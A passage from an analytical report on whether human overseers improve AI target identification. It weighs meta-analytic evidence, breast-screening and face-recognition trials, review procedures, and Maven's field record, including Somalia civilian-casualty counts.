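| AI alone better than human alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human alone better than AI alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

Teams did better on creation tasks, in which people write or draw something open-ended, than on decision tasks, in which people choose from fixed options or give a number. Taken alone, though, the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines coming up with ideas, which people do well, with routine filling-in, which AI does well.

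Target identification is a decision task that often uses images and often requires a yes or no answer. Teams roughly matched their better member on image tasks but did clearly worse than that member on yes/no tasks. The comparisons take one feature at a time, so they do not show how teams do on yes/no questions about images.

Results differed most by whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. Teams gained when the human was stronger and lost when the AI was. The clinical cases of Campagner and colleagues show the same pattern. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

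An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. If the errors on the birds were independent, at least one of the two was right on about 95% of the photographs. In that case, the team achieved nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement over people alone.

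The suspicion may be right, but the comparison can't prove it, because people who simply stick to their first answers produce the same pattern, as the clinical cases showed.

### Is the average too pessimistic?

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and later papers reported better results. The average g was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. Experiments with deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, averaged −0.02, compared with −0.59 for those with simpler models. Vaccaro and colleagues think the trend may reflect progress, though much slower than that of AI itself.

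Later evidence does not suggest that newer AI has solved the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself, covers experiments with generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier meta-analysis. It puts synergy at −0.35 across 54 experiments, or −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. It could use 451 experiments for augmentation because that comparison does not require a score for the AI alone, which most researchers still seem not to report. Much generative AI produces text, so the update addresses the objection about old systems only in general terms and provides little evidence about software that classifies vehicles.

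A second complaint is that laboratory tasks are artificial. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that their results apply only to the tasks, procedures and participants that researchers chose to study. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and reports that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, so people could not learn when to trust the AI. Experiments that did tell them showed higher synergy, but the evidence is tentative. The lack of feedback may explain part of the loss, but Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw the right answer after every image and still did worse than their aid. In any case, an overseer in the field is more like the participants who got no feedback.

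Others object that average accuracy is the wrong measure. One referee, whose comments are in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear its rare but serious errors, which barely affect an average. In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues added a passage recommending measures that weight each kind of error by how serious its consequences are. This concedes the point, because their data do not include that information.

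In the 1,000-vehicle example, the overseer's veto prevents 76 of the sensor's false calls but adds 9 misses. The veto is therefore worth having unless a missed target is more than about eight times as bad as a false call. An air-defence crew might well consider a miss ten times as bad, in which case using the sensor alone would be better.

The most serious objection concerns the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues compare each team with whichever member scored better in the experiment, but a military choosing a new system has to decide before it has any scores. According to MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), the teams did not surpass AI systems working alone. In the supplement to the meta-analysis, however, the average team was ahead of the AI alone by 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Always using the AI would have done no better than using the teams, always using people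 would have done worse, and only choosing the better member every time would have done better.

Taking the higher of two measured scores as the baseline also makes it slightly too hard to beat. Suppose the human and the machine are each right 80% of the time, but their measured scores are typically off by two points. The higher score will then average about 81%, so an equally accurate team will seem to be a point worse.

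These criticisms are fair, but they support teams less than they seem to. The teams' lead of 0.30 over the AI comes from the tasks where people were stronger, on which teams beat the AI by 2.20. Where the AI was stronger, teams trailed it by 0.53. A military can usually find out which member is stronger by running a trial that scores each one alone. A team still has some value as insurance when the stronger member changes with conditions, as it did between clear weather and snow in the earlier example, and nobody can tell which conditions apply.

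### Partners that fail on different cases

A team faces a hard test when the machine is already the stronger member, or when its errors look too numerous for a person to sort out. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an early military success in the second case with a sentry system that combined a wide-angle camera, a radar, image-recognition software and a cap that records electrical activity in the brain. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) describes how the software and a person both processed the imagery. When the person saw something significant, the cap picked up a P300, a spike in brain activity that can occur even if the person has not consciously noticed anything.

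In tests with footage from desert and rain forest, the system caught 91% of incidents, such as people on foot or approaching vehicles. It raised false alarms 0.2% of the time, compared with 35% for the software alone. DARPA said that adding the radar brought accuracy close to 100%.

A stricter software setting could hardly have done this by itself. If the two percentages are shares of harmless scenes, the full system had a d′ of about 4.2. To match that while raising false alarms on 35% of harmless scenes, the software alone would have needed to catch more than 99.99% of incidents. The person must have added information, most likely by dismissing things that fooled the software but would not fool a human.

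The evidence has large gaps, though. The magazine reports that the system outperformed people and machines working alone, but it gives no hit rate for the software alone and no score for people on the same footage. It says unaided people detect only 47% of visible dangers, but that figure comes from other military studies. It is unclear how much the brain signals contributed, since a person pressing a button might have filtered out the same false alarms. The tests also covered only detection, not identification.

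Valeriani and Poli (2019) published much fuller data on a related task in *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*. Ten people each saw 288 images of crowded indoor scenes for 0.3 seconds apiece and decided whether a particular person was present. That person appeared in a quarter of the images. A face-recognition network judged the same images.

| | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
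|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 72.3% | 56.9% | 22.6% |
| Network | 84.4% | 41.7% | 1.4% |

The participants scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by answering "absent" every time, but they found more of the targets than the network did. The network's sensitivity (d′) was about 2.0 and the average person's was about 0.9, nearly the same as the values for the machine and the human in the earlier example of ideal weighting. That example suggests that one person could add only a little to the network.

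Valeriani and Poli therefore added several people. For every possible group of participants, a program counted each person's answer as a vote and weighted it by confidence, which a second program estimated from the person's brain signals. The network voted too, with a weight that grew as its evidence became clearer. Valeriani (2019) reports in *Humans and machines can improve accuracy when they work together* that groups of people never reached the network's accuracy, whatever their size. Groups of at least five people plus the network were significantly more accurate than people or the network alone.

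The gain had to come almost entirely from finding targets that the network had missed, because only 3 of the network's 45 errors were false alarms. People could help because they missed the same faces as the network hardly more often than chance would predict, although they tended to miss the same faces as each other. According to the published rates, a person and the network would disagree on about 30% of the images if their errors were independent, and on average they disagreed on 29%. Two people with independent errors would disagree on about 39%, but the participants disagreed with each other on only 31%. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar contrast with their photographs.

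This experiment does not establish that a military should use five-person crews. The participants never saw the network's answers or each other's, and a program formed the groups afterwards. The images appeared so briefly that people performed far worse than they could have with a longer look. Valeriani and Poli also tried several voting methods and many group sizes, so five is just the size at which their data happened to show a clear advantage. They suggest comparing such groups with ensembles of several networks, which could cost much less than five people wearing electrode caps.

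### Knowing when the machine is wrong

In both of these cases, a program combined the human and machine judgements. People can also combine them themselves if the aid gives them a usable signal of its own mistakes, as Li and Steyvers (2025) showed with 110 participants in *Beyond Accuracy*. Each participant watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw an aid's answer and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and could change their own answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials.

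Li and Steyvers gave each participant one of five aids, which they had built to differ in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5 the confidence is useless for telling them apart, and at 1 the separation is perfect.

| Aid's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | Person alone | Person with the aid |
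|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the first aid, people did little better than if they had always copied it. With the fourth, they beat the aid by 12 points, although it was more accurate than they were alone. The last aid was no more accurate than the participants alone, yet people who used it did as well as those who used the best of the others.

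The mathematics is simple when confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. The person accepts the aid's answer whenever it is right and uses their own judgement on the rest:

team's accuracy = aid's accuracy + (1 − aid's accuracy) × person's accuracy

For the last aid, this gives a limit of 55% + 45% × 57%, or about 81%, if people are as accurate on the aid's mistakes as on other images. The participants reached 78%, close to that limit. For the fourth aid, the limit is 84%, and they achieved a smaller share of the possible gain.

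This kind of signal differs from calibration. An aid that was right 66% of the time and displayed "66%" beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but no one could use the number to spot its errors. This difference may also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence. Confidence scores help only if they are informative, and the study's comparison combined good and bad scores.

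Bartlett and McCarley's participants appeared to ignore the strength of their aid's evidence, though it was informative. Li and Steyvers's aids reported confidence on the same scale participants used to rate their own, and were wrong often enough that ignoring the number hurt performance. Either difference could explain the contrasting results. An identification aid in the field may also be less helpful than Li and Steyvers's fourth aid, whose confidence scores they constructed to be almost perfect. A real classifier can be very confident about a vehicle unlike anything in its training images.

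*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists judged cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own evidence, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled.

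Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, it is best to send each case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hemmer and colleagues divided images between a person and a classifier in a similar way. The classifier estimated how confident a person would be about each image, labelled the image itself if its own confidence was higher, and otherwise passed it to the person. The person alone was right 67% of the time, the classifier alone 75% and the combination 84%.

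### What the successful teams had in common

When the machine was the stronger member, teams usually succeeded by not leaving the person to choose between their own answer and the machine's. The classifier in Hemmer's experiment assigned the pictures, and a program counted the votes in the face search. The sentry's reactions went straight from the cap to DARPA's software. In another experiment in the meta-analysis, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then produced the final assessment. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 93%.

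A division of labour fixed in advance does not guarantee a gain. Lai and colleagues had an AI write summaries that people then edited. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for people writing alone and 4.7 for the AI alone. Starting from the AI's draft seems to have made people's summaries worse.

This is a problem for militaries, because doctrine tends to let the overseer accept or reject what the aid proposes. That arrangement accounts for most of the losses in the meta-analysis. A military could instead have the overseer record an independent judgement, let a program combine it with the aid's, and let a commander who sees the result decide whether to attack. A human would still be in charge of the attack but would not have to guess which identification to believe. None of these experiments tested this approach, and the commander may overrule the combined identification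 when it is right.

The person also has to contribute something the machine lacks. Radiologists gained from contextual information, and the people in the face search noticed faces the network missed.

Most of the successes also relied on practice cases with known answers. Valeriani and Poli used 252 of the 288 images to train the program that read people's confidence and to set the network's threshold. They tested both on the other 36 images, and repeated this until every image had been tested. The test images came from the same cameras and showed the same two wanted people as the training images. Li and Steyvers told participants the right answer after every trial. In a new theatre of war, with unfamiliar vehicles and an enemy who uses decoys, a military would have few such cases at the start, and weights learned elsewhere could favour the less reliable member of the team.

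## Which working procedures help the human catch the machine's errors?

A military that lacks the confirmed cases to learn good weights can still decide who judges first, what the reviewer sees, and what happens when the person and the machine disagree. With the same software, these choices can make the difference between one false target getting through and five.

### Confirming what the machine proposes

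In the simplest procedure, the machine proposes a target and a person confirms or rejects it. The camera and the radar in the earlier example both label about 50 of the 1,000 vehicles as targets, and on average 40.5 of these are targets and 9.5 are not. Suppose a reviewer examines each flagged vehicle, approves 90% of the real targets and 10% of the others, and makes errors that are independent of the sensors' errors. The reviewer then approves about 36 real targets and 1 false one, so 97% of the approved vehicles are targets, compared with 81% before the review. The reviewer also rejects about four real targets.

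If the reviewer is rushed, approves half of the flags without looking and examines the rest as carefully as before, about 5 false targets remain. The records look the same in both cases, because every flag has a person's approval.

A reviewer who only confirms the machine's flags never sees the 9.5 targets the sensors leave unflagged. A reviewer who watches the whole scene might find them, but marks on the display draw attention to themselves. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes an experiment with medical images by Alberdi and colleagues, in which marking the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing. It also describes a laboratory experiment by Drew and colleagues, in which people looked for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background. Eye tracking showed that marks narrowed the area they searched.

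The procedure works better in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video and the doctor inspects each one. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. A false mark leads only to a closer look, so the software can mark doubtful spots too. The review also describes a study in which doctors' detection rate without the software fell from 28% to 22% after its use became routine. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. But if reviewers do lose the skill to judge alone, they can no longer check the machine.

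### Judging before the machine's answer appears

A military can keep the aid's marks from drawing the overseer's attention away from unmarked targets by hiding them until the overseer has recorded a judgement. Kneusel and Mozer describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which marks shown together with the image made radiologists perform worse, mainly because they found fewer of the unmarked targets. Marks shown after the radiologists had made a first interpretation had little effect.

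So the delay removed the harm and most of the benefit. Answering first does not protect people from bad advice, since Holbrook's participants made their identifications before the robot spoke and still reversed most of the ones it disputed.

Recording the overseer's answer before they see the aid's label is useful mainly because a program can then combine the two. If the target's true identity later becomes known, analysts can also estimate how accurate the overseer and the aid are alone and how much their errors overlap. If the overseer sees the aid's label first, analysts cannot separate the two judgements afterwards.

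This procedure takes longer because the overseer has to judge every vehicle, not just the flagged ones. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 vehicles take more than eight hours, while the 50 flagged ones take 25 minutes.

### Two blind judgements and a comparison

Breast screening offers the best-tested versions of these procedures. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and recall the woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. If the two disagree, other specialists settle the case in a step called arbitration. Researchers have tried AI both as an extra reader and as a replacement for the second specialist.

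GEMINI, a study in one region of Scotland, added an extra review after routine reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women without seeing the AI's opinion. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Two or three reviewers looked at each of these cases again and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the number found by 10%.

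| Time spent on the extra review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The reviews took about 12 hours in total, estimated from the midpoint of each time band, or roughly an hour for each extra cancer found. Reviewers almost always rejected the AI's flag when they reviewed it quickly, and they usually took longer to accept one. Hard cases take longer anyway, so the table doesn't prove that reviewers find more cancers when they take longer. But it is still a useful comparison for targeting, where a review that ends in approval after a few seconds reverses this pattern.

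The extra look increased the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues then simulated also letting the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. Together, the two changes kept the 10% gain in cancers detected, left recalls almost unchanged and cut the number of human readings by up to 31%. The reduction in readings was 19% if three people took part in each arbitration.

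Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with AI. They used old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and had 22 specialists arbitrate the cases in pairs. Accuracy hardly changed. After arbitration, the first reader with the AI caught 49.2% of cancers, and two human readers caught 48.0%. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI halved the number of first-stage human readings, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. A larger NHS study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimates 60% more arbitration readings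 and 32% less reading time overall.

The arbitrators were good at catching the AI's false alarms. They overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 wrong recalls (74%) and 93 correct ones, so 96% of these overrides were right by the measure in the earlier section. But most of the 93 were cancers that became apparent only later, the kind the AI could help most with. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of such cancers. Arbitration discarded three-quarters of these flags, which eliminated the AI's advantage in finding these cancers early.

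The arbitrators overruled correct AI alarms partly because true alarms were so rare. More than nine in ten arbitrated cases involved no cancer, so the arbitrators rejected most of them. The AI had also marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known. In those cases, the arbitrators could inspect the marked spot, correctly find nothing there and still reach the wrong decision about the woman. A targeting system that gives the right label but the wrong position would encourage the same mistake.

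### What the reviewer knows that the machine does not

The reviewer in the two-sensor example removed nearly all of the false flags because their errors were independent of the sensors'. An equally diligent reviewer who sees only the image that misled the camera's software, and is misled by it in half of the cases, would approve 4.75 of the 9.5 false flags. That is about as many as the reviewer who approves half of the flags without looking. They would still reject four real targets. Showing this reviewer new information would help more than making them slow down.

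Screening readers can check an AI's flags against earlier images and the patient's history. When GEMINI's reviewers rejected an AI flag, their reason in 54% of cases was that the mammogram showed no notable change from an earlier one. In other cases they knew of a scar from surgery, or that an earlier examination of the same spot had found no cancer. The AI tool in the study by Warren and colleagues did not use earlier images, so the arbitrators could check its flags against evidence it had not processed.

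The extra information can also mislead. Three-quarters of the 93 cancers that the arbitrators wrongly dismissed had earlier images, compared with about half of the cases they arbitrated with the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that some of these cancers looked unchanged since the last visit, which reassured the readers.

For a vehicle, the equivalent of the earlier mammogram might be footage of where it came from, the positions of friendly units, or a report from someone who can see it. A cropped image labelled "target" gives the overseer little information that the software lacked, and a map or database entry the software has already used adds none.

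### Letting the machine handle the clear cases

Reviewers' time is scarce, so another procedure leaves the clear cases to the machine and the doubtful ones to people. The largest randomised test of a related idea is the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two human readers. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it (Lund University, 2026). It also marked suspicious findings for them. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group had a single reader.

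With the AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results, which address the worry that the reduced reading let some cancers through. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, the limit set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women (the specificity) in both groups.

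MASAI compared the team with two people and had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show whether there was synergy. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's sorting from that of its marks. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that programmes in Denmark and Germany that introduced AI without randomisation also found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Recalls fell by about a fifth in Denmark and stayed level in Germany.

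In MASAI a person still read every mammogram. A later trial, AITIC, let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial included 31,301 women. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. Recalls also rose by 15%, and the trial failed its own test that they should not get meaningfully worse. The rise came with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a layered form of X-ray imaging, detection and recalls both stayed about the same, so the procedure's effect depended on the sensor.

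*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College proposal by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, would let detections skip re-inspection by an analyst when the software is confident they are targets, whereas AITIC's software cleared cases that looked harmless. Doubtful detections would wait in a queue. The commander's tolerance for risk would determine how confident the software must be, and an officer would still have to validate and authorise every fire mission. The scheme is meant to relieve a bottleneck in analysis. Satellites could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds, and an analyst would need about 17 hours to inspect 1,000 of them at one minute each.

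When only low-scoring or conflicting cases go to a reviewer, the machine's confident errors go unchecked. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data and that adversaries try to spoof them. A good decoy gets a high score and so bypasses the reviewer. The officer at the end is then the first person to look at it and has the least time to do so. In the two-sensor example, a reviewer who receives only conflicts would see none of the 9.5 false flags on which both sensors agree.

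Clearing cases automatically also hides the targets the machine misses. Lowrance and colleagues say that only analysts who check sensor data without any cues from the AI can find them. In the example, both sensors label the same 770 vehicles "non-target", and if their misses are independent, these vehicles include only half a target on average. Spot-checking a tenth of them takes an analyst 39 minutes and will almost never turn up a target. The check is still worth repeating over many days, because it is the only way to learn that the sensors have started to miss the same targets.

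*Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2021) models a person whose accuracy falls as the machine refers more cases. For any given workload, the best policy in this model is to refer the cases where a fresh human analysis helps most. These may not be the cases the machine is least sure about, since a person may be no better than the software at identifying a vehicle hidden by cloud.

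### A second look when the judgements conflict

When two judgements conflict, the procedure can also send a sensor back for another look. *Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (2016) describes a camera drone that flies over a series of objects, which a human operator classifies as true or false targets. A program decides whether the drone should return to an object, and at what height and angle. It uses measurements of how often this operator confuses true and false targets under each viewing condition to estimate when another view is likely to change the answer. With the program, the operator called 5% of false targets true and missed 12% of true ones, significantly better than without it. The experiment tested only one operator, and the program had been fitted to that person.

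Time spent over the object also matters. *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop* (2023) models the operator's chance of a correct classification as depending on how long the drone stays and how much time passes between visits. Staying longer at one object leaves less time for the others.

A different kind of sensor usually adds more than a second look with the same one. The Swedish trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* invited women when the human readers and the AI disagreed, meaning that the readers had found nothing but the AI score was in the top 6.9%. It randomly assigned about half of the volunteers to a magnetic resonance scan, which does not depend on X-rays.

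The table below compares the procedures for the vehicles. It assumes that the reviewer and a third sensor each pass 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, with independent errors, and that each review takes 30 seconds.

| Procedure after the camera and radar report | Vehicles reviewed | Review time | Targets found, out of 50 | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System accepts agreed "target" labels, no review | 0 | 0 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
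| Reviewer checks agreed "target" labels | 50 | 25 min | 36.5 | 1.0 |
| Same, but reviewer approves half without looking | 25 | 13 min | 38.5 | 5.2 |
| System accepts agreed labels, reviewer settles conflicts | 180 | 90 min | 48.6 | 26.6 |
| Reviewer checks agreed labels and settles conflicts | 230 | 115 min | 44.6 | 18.1 |
| Third sensor checks conflicts, reviewer checks all remaining flags | 75 | 38 min | 43.7 | 2.7 |

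The last procedure finds seven more targets than a check of the agreed labels alone. It adds fewer than two false calls and takes 13 more minutes of review. It also needs 180 extra sensor looks, and the vehicle may drive off before the drone arrives. The result in the fifth row is fragile too. If 230 reviews in a row tire the reviewer so much that they pass 80% of targets and 20% of non-targets, they find about 40 targets and make 36 false calls.

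Much also depends on what happens after a reviewer rejects a flag. If the overseer from the start of the report, who is right 80% of the time, checks the 50 agreed flags, they reject 7.6 false flags and 8.1 real targets, so more than half of the rejections are wrong. If a rejection only puts the vehicle on hold and sends the third sensor to it, the sensor restores about 7 of the 8 lost targets and lets back in less than one false flag, using about 16 extra looks.

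Each detector's responsibility should match its ability. An overseer who is less accurate than the sensors are when they agree should be able to put an attack on hold, while a final veto should go to someone with decisive evidence, such as an officer in radio contact with the vehicle's crew. A commander who thinks a false call is much worse than a miss may still prefer to give the overseer a final veto, since it leaves 1.9 false calls, compared with 2.7 for the hold. A reviewer who sees only flagged vehicles can't be responsible for targets the sensors missed.

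A hold before firing works when the target is a parked vehicle or a building. An air-defence crew facing an incoming missile has no time for one, because waiting would mean failing to intercept it.

### Confidence scores, explanations and warnings

Information shown with the machine's answer could also help the reviewer catch errors. Kneusel and Mozer compared boxes around likely targets with "soft highlighting", which makes an item stand out more the likelier the software thinks it is a target. In their first experiment, 25 online workers had 15 seconds to find ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits. Halfway through, they had found 54% of the 2s with soft highlighting from a very weak aid (d′ of 0.75) and 49% without any highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer acknowledge that they searched their data for this effect. Over seven experiments, some of them with natural images and a real classifier, soft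 highlighting did better than boxes.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants ignored a number that gave much the same information as the shading. Shading may work better because nobody has to stop and read it. The tasks also differed, since the online workers had to find things rather than judge what they were.

The AI tool that Warren and colleagues tested drew boxes without scores. The cancers that arbitrators wrongly dismissed had nearly three times as many stray boxes as those they accepted, and these stray boxes may have led arbitrators to distrust the correct box as well. Warren and colleagues recommend showing a confidence value for each box and providing better explanations, but they did not test either.

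Explanations of the machine's labels have a weak record so far. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that they did not significantly increase synergy. An explanation that highlights a turret gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong label more persuasive if the highlighted object is actually a water tank.

No trial here compared reviewers who had been given a list of a tool's known biases with reviewers who had not. In the study of arbitrators, 12 of the 21 who answered a survey said by the end that the tool was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, which are small mineral deposits. They had learned this largely by using it. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians with training in AI, so general education seems not to be enough.

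### From the screening clinic to targeting

A screening recall is a mild decision, because a woman who does not have cancer has further tests and goes home. It corresponds to sending another sensor. Of the 55 women recalled after GEMINI's extra review, 44 did not have cancer, and this rate of one cancer in five recalls is normal for the centre. An army that used the same thresholds to decide whether to attack would hit four wrong vehicles for every right one.

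Screening results can also be checked against later evidence. Biopsies show whether recalled patients have cancer, and cancers that appear later reveal misses, which is how MASAI could count them. After an air strike, there may be nobody to establish what the vehicle was, and a target that drove away leaves no record.

Even with standard images and a stable population, the software needed local adjustment. GEMINI's AI flagged 14.6% of mammograms, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating it, but the schedule did not allow that. The tool in the study by Warren and colleagues seemed to do worse on images from one manufacturer's machines, which had supplied under 1% of its training images, although this finding rests on only 35 cancers. Both tools also excluded around a tenth of women, who still needed two human readers. Roads in a war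 zone change faster than mammography machines, and an enemy, unlike a tumour, can disguise itself in response to the software.

The findings about workload should carry over more easily, because they depend on how often two judges disagree and not on what they are judging. A military that replaces a second analyst with software should expect more disagreements, and will need its most experienced people to settle them. MASAI's gains may carry over less well, because they came from trained radiologists who got a second opinion from the AI on a question they answer every working day. A soldier with an unfamiliar system may have much less to add.

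## What do the records of military use show?

Soldiers have used one targeting system, Maven, for long enough that its record should show whether and how much they improve its targeting. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply image recognition to drone footage. The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar, infrared and location data in one map. It outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. People review the map and authorise any attack.

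### 60% for Maven, 84% for the analysts

The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts and that the system did worse elsewhere. The newsletter drew on Bloomberg, whose reporter Katrina Manson had visited the corps and, she told Tech Policy Press, was given an unclassified demonstration.

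No figure for Maven and the analysts together accompanied these two, so they can't show whether the team did better than the analysts alone. They don't even settle which member was better. "Correctly identified" probably means the hit rate, and a hit rate means little without a false alarm rate. In the 1,000-vehicle example, some invented false alarm rates give very different results:

| Judge | False alarm rate (assumed) | Targets found, out of 50 | False calls | "Target" calls that are right | d′ |
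|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 60% hit rate | 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 76% | 2.58 |
| Maven, 60% hit rate | 20% | 30 | 190 | 14% | 1.09 |
| Analyst, 84% hit rate | 10% | 42 | 95 | 31% | 2.28 |

The software in the first row is better than the analyst at telling targets from other vehicles, and the software in the second row is much worse.

If both figures are hit rates on the same objects, a team's hit rate could have been well above or well below the analysts' 84%, depending on its procedure. A team that accepts an identification from either member would find between 84% and 100% of the targets, and about 94% if the two miss targets independently. A team that requires both to agree would find between 44% and 60%, and about 50% with independent misses.

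In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the corps developed the system, Probasco (2024) writes that Maven highlights images for analysts to review. Analysts who look only at highlighted images are working under the stricter rule, and can't find more than 60% of the targets however good they are. They may still find more targets than they would alone, because nobody can inspect every image. An analyst with time for a tenth of the images would find about 8% of the targets alone. If Maven screened every image first, the same analyst might find 50%, provided there was time to review all the highlighted images. The analyst would find many more targets, but no single identification would be more reliable than the analyst's own.

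Later publications add little about accuracy. Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) contains lower figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats from an article in The Intercept. Maven's first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These models were older than the ones behind the 60% figure, so the numbers don't show a decline. Probasco reports that soldiers once noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Recognizing this kind of problem gave the team its advantage in the snow example, but she does not report how much the algorithm's performance fell or how much it then improved.

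Most published figures measure speed. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff, and army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports for CNN that General Michael Kurilla, who led the US bombing of Iran in 2025, said his command had built a system able to strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson, who says that the number of targets a day rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 after large language models were added, and who thinks the faster process is eroding people's ability to cross-check.

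### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to measure Maven's effect in the field comes from Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, starts from Manson's report that Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and The Intercept published a version of the same analysis. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives these counts:

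| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

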